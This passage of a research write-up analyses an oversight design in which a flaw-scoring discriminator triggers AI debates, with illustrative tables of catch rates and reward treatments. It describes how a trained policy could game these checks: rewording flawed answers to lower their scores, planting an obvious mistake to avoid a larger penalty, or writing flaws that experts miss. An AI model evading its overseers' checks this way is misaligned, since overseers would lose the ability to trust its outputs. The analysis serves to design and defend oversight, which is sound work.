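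Whether a discriminator trained to predict debate verdicts can catch flaws that debates miss depends on why debates miss them. Suppose debates expose 60% of flawed answers and wrongly condemn 5% of sound ones. If debates miss flaws at random, the discriminator will learn to score flawed answers at about 0.6 and sound ones at about 0.05. A threshold of 0.3 would then catch even the flaws that individual debates missed. But if the other 40% of flawed answers all contain a kind of flaw that no critic can state, the discriminator will learn from the verdicts that such answers are sound, and will score them at about 0.05 too. To catch them, the overseer needs a score based on something other than debate verdicts.

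### A flag that triggers a debate

An overseer with such a score could combine it with debate as follows:

1. The discriminator scores each answer.
2. A high score triggers a debate, and so does a random draw for some of the other answers.
3. The judge doesn't see the score, so the debate remains a separate check.
4. The debate counts as finding a flaw only if the critic names one and the judge accepts it after checking.

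None of the sources tests this design, so what follows is an analysis with illustrative numbers. Take 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them flawed, and the earlier discriminator that flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. Let debates find 60% of flaws and wrongly condemn 5% of sound answers, whatever the score. These rates are close to those of the gpt-oss judge, which rejected 58% of the wrong programs and 5% of the correct ones after a debate. If every answer went to debate, the results would be:

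| Flaw score | Debate | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Chance of a flaw | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Finds a flaw | 480 | 45 | 91% | Rejecting the answer and lowering its reward |
| High | Finds nothing | 320 | 855 | 27% | Holding the answer back or asking an expert |
| Low | Finds a flaw | 120 | 405 | 23% | Having a person check the named flaw |
| Low | Finds nothing | 80 | 7,695 | 1% | Accepting the answer, with occasional expert checks |

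When a debate finds a flaw in an answer with a low score, the judge has usually made a mistake, because sound answers far outnumber flawed ones. But a person can easily settle the disagreement by checking the named flaw. If it is real, the overseer has found something that the discriminator misses and can use it in future tests. If it isn't, the overseer has learned what kind of false objection fools the judge.

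The overseer could also decide everything by a fixed rule:

| Reject the answer if | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high | 800 | 900 |
| The debate finds a flaw | 600 | 450 |
| Both | 480 | 45 |
| Either | 920 | 1,305 |

Compared with debate, the score catches 200 more flaws but rejects 450 more sound answers. It is the better guide if missing a flaw is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a sound answer. An overseer who must avoid losing sound answers can reject an answer only when both methods flag it, while one who must avoid missing flaws can reject it when either does.

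These figures hold only if the score and the debate miss flaws independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, more flawed answers pass both, and the 1% is too low.

### High score, no flaw found

The 1,175 answers with a high score and an uneventful debate are the hardest to deal with. Most are sound in this example, but they still contain almost a third of all the flaws. The debate may have found nothing because there was no flaw, because the critic couldn't convince the judge, or because neither debater could locate the faulty step, as with obfuscated arguments.

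How this case should affect training depends on how the policy's answers compare with one another. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question. Two have low scores and pass their debates, so each earns 1. One has a flaw that a debate confirmed, so it earns 0. The fourth has a high score, but its debate found nothing. The table shows how far each answer's reward lies above or below the average for the question:

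| Treatment of the fourth answer | Each accepted answer | Answer with a confirmed flaw | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1, trusting the debate | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Leave it out of the update | +0.33 | −0.67 | None |
| Reward of 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Penalty of −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

#### Withholding the reward

Giving the fourth answer a reward of 0 has exactly the same effect as a confirmed flaw. To withhold judgment, the overseer has to leave the answer out of the update. The policy then doesn't learn to repeat or avoid it, though the answer's probability still shifts slightly as the other answers become more or less likely.

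If training leaves out answers that the discriminator scores as flawed when nobody can name the flaw, those flaws persist. If every answer to a hard question is left out, the policy learns nothing from that question. The policy also still has an incentive to evade the discriminator, because it can earn the full reward by rewording a flawed answer so that its score drops.

#### Penalizing the answer

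A penalty discourages flaws that nobody can name, but in this example it would apply to 855 sound answers and only 320 flawed ones. The policy would learn to avoid whatever raises the score, which might include correct but unusual methods. The penalty would also give the policy the strongest incentive to evade the discriminator.

A penalty of −1 for an unexplained flag could also lead the policy to add an obvious mistake for the critic to find, since an answer with a confirmed flaw earns 0. The penalty for an unexplained flag should therefore never be larger than the one for a confirmed flaw.

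The case for a penalty is stronger if most of these answers are flawed, which could be true if the critic often recognizes errors but can't convince the judge. To find out, the overseer needs someone who can establish the truth about at least some of them.

#### Sending the answer to an expert

An expert can tell which answers are sound, so training can reward those and discourage the flawed ones. The other treatments cannot do this, because they treat all 1,175 answers alike. If the expert confirms that an unusual answer is sound, the answer earns 1 and the policy learns that the unusual method is acceptable. If the expert finds a flaw, the answer earns 0, and the expert's explanation can help train the critic to name similar flaws. Kenton and colleagues' critic improved slowly, which suggests that training the critic this way may take a long time even with correct labels.

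Reviewing all of these answers would probably cost too much. The overseer could send a random tenth, about 118 answers, to experts and leave the rest out of the update. About 32 of the 118 would be flawed. If experts could recognize all of them, the overseer could also estimate how often an unexplained flag is right after a debate has found no flaw. The policy could still avoid expert review by lowering its flaw scores, so some answers that pass both checks need review too, as in the protocol with random audits.

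Sometimes the expert will also find no flaw but be unable to confirm that the answer is sound. Rewarding such an answer would teach the policy to write flaws that even experts miss, so the update should exclude it. The overseer can still use the score to choose which answer to release, for example by preferring another answer to the same question that has a low score and has passed its own debate.
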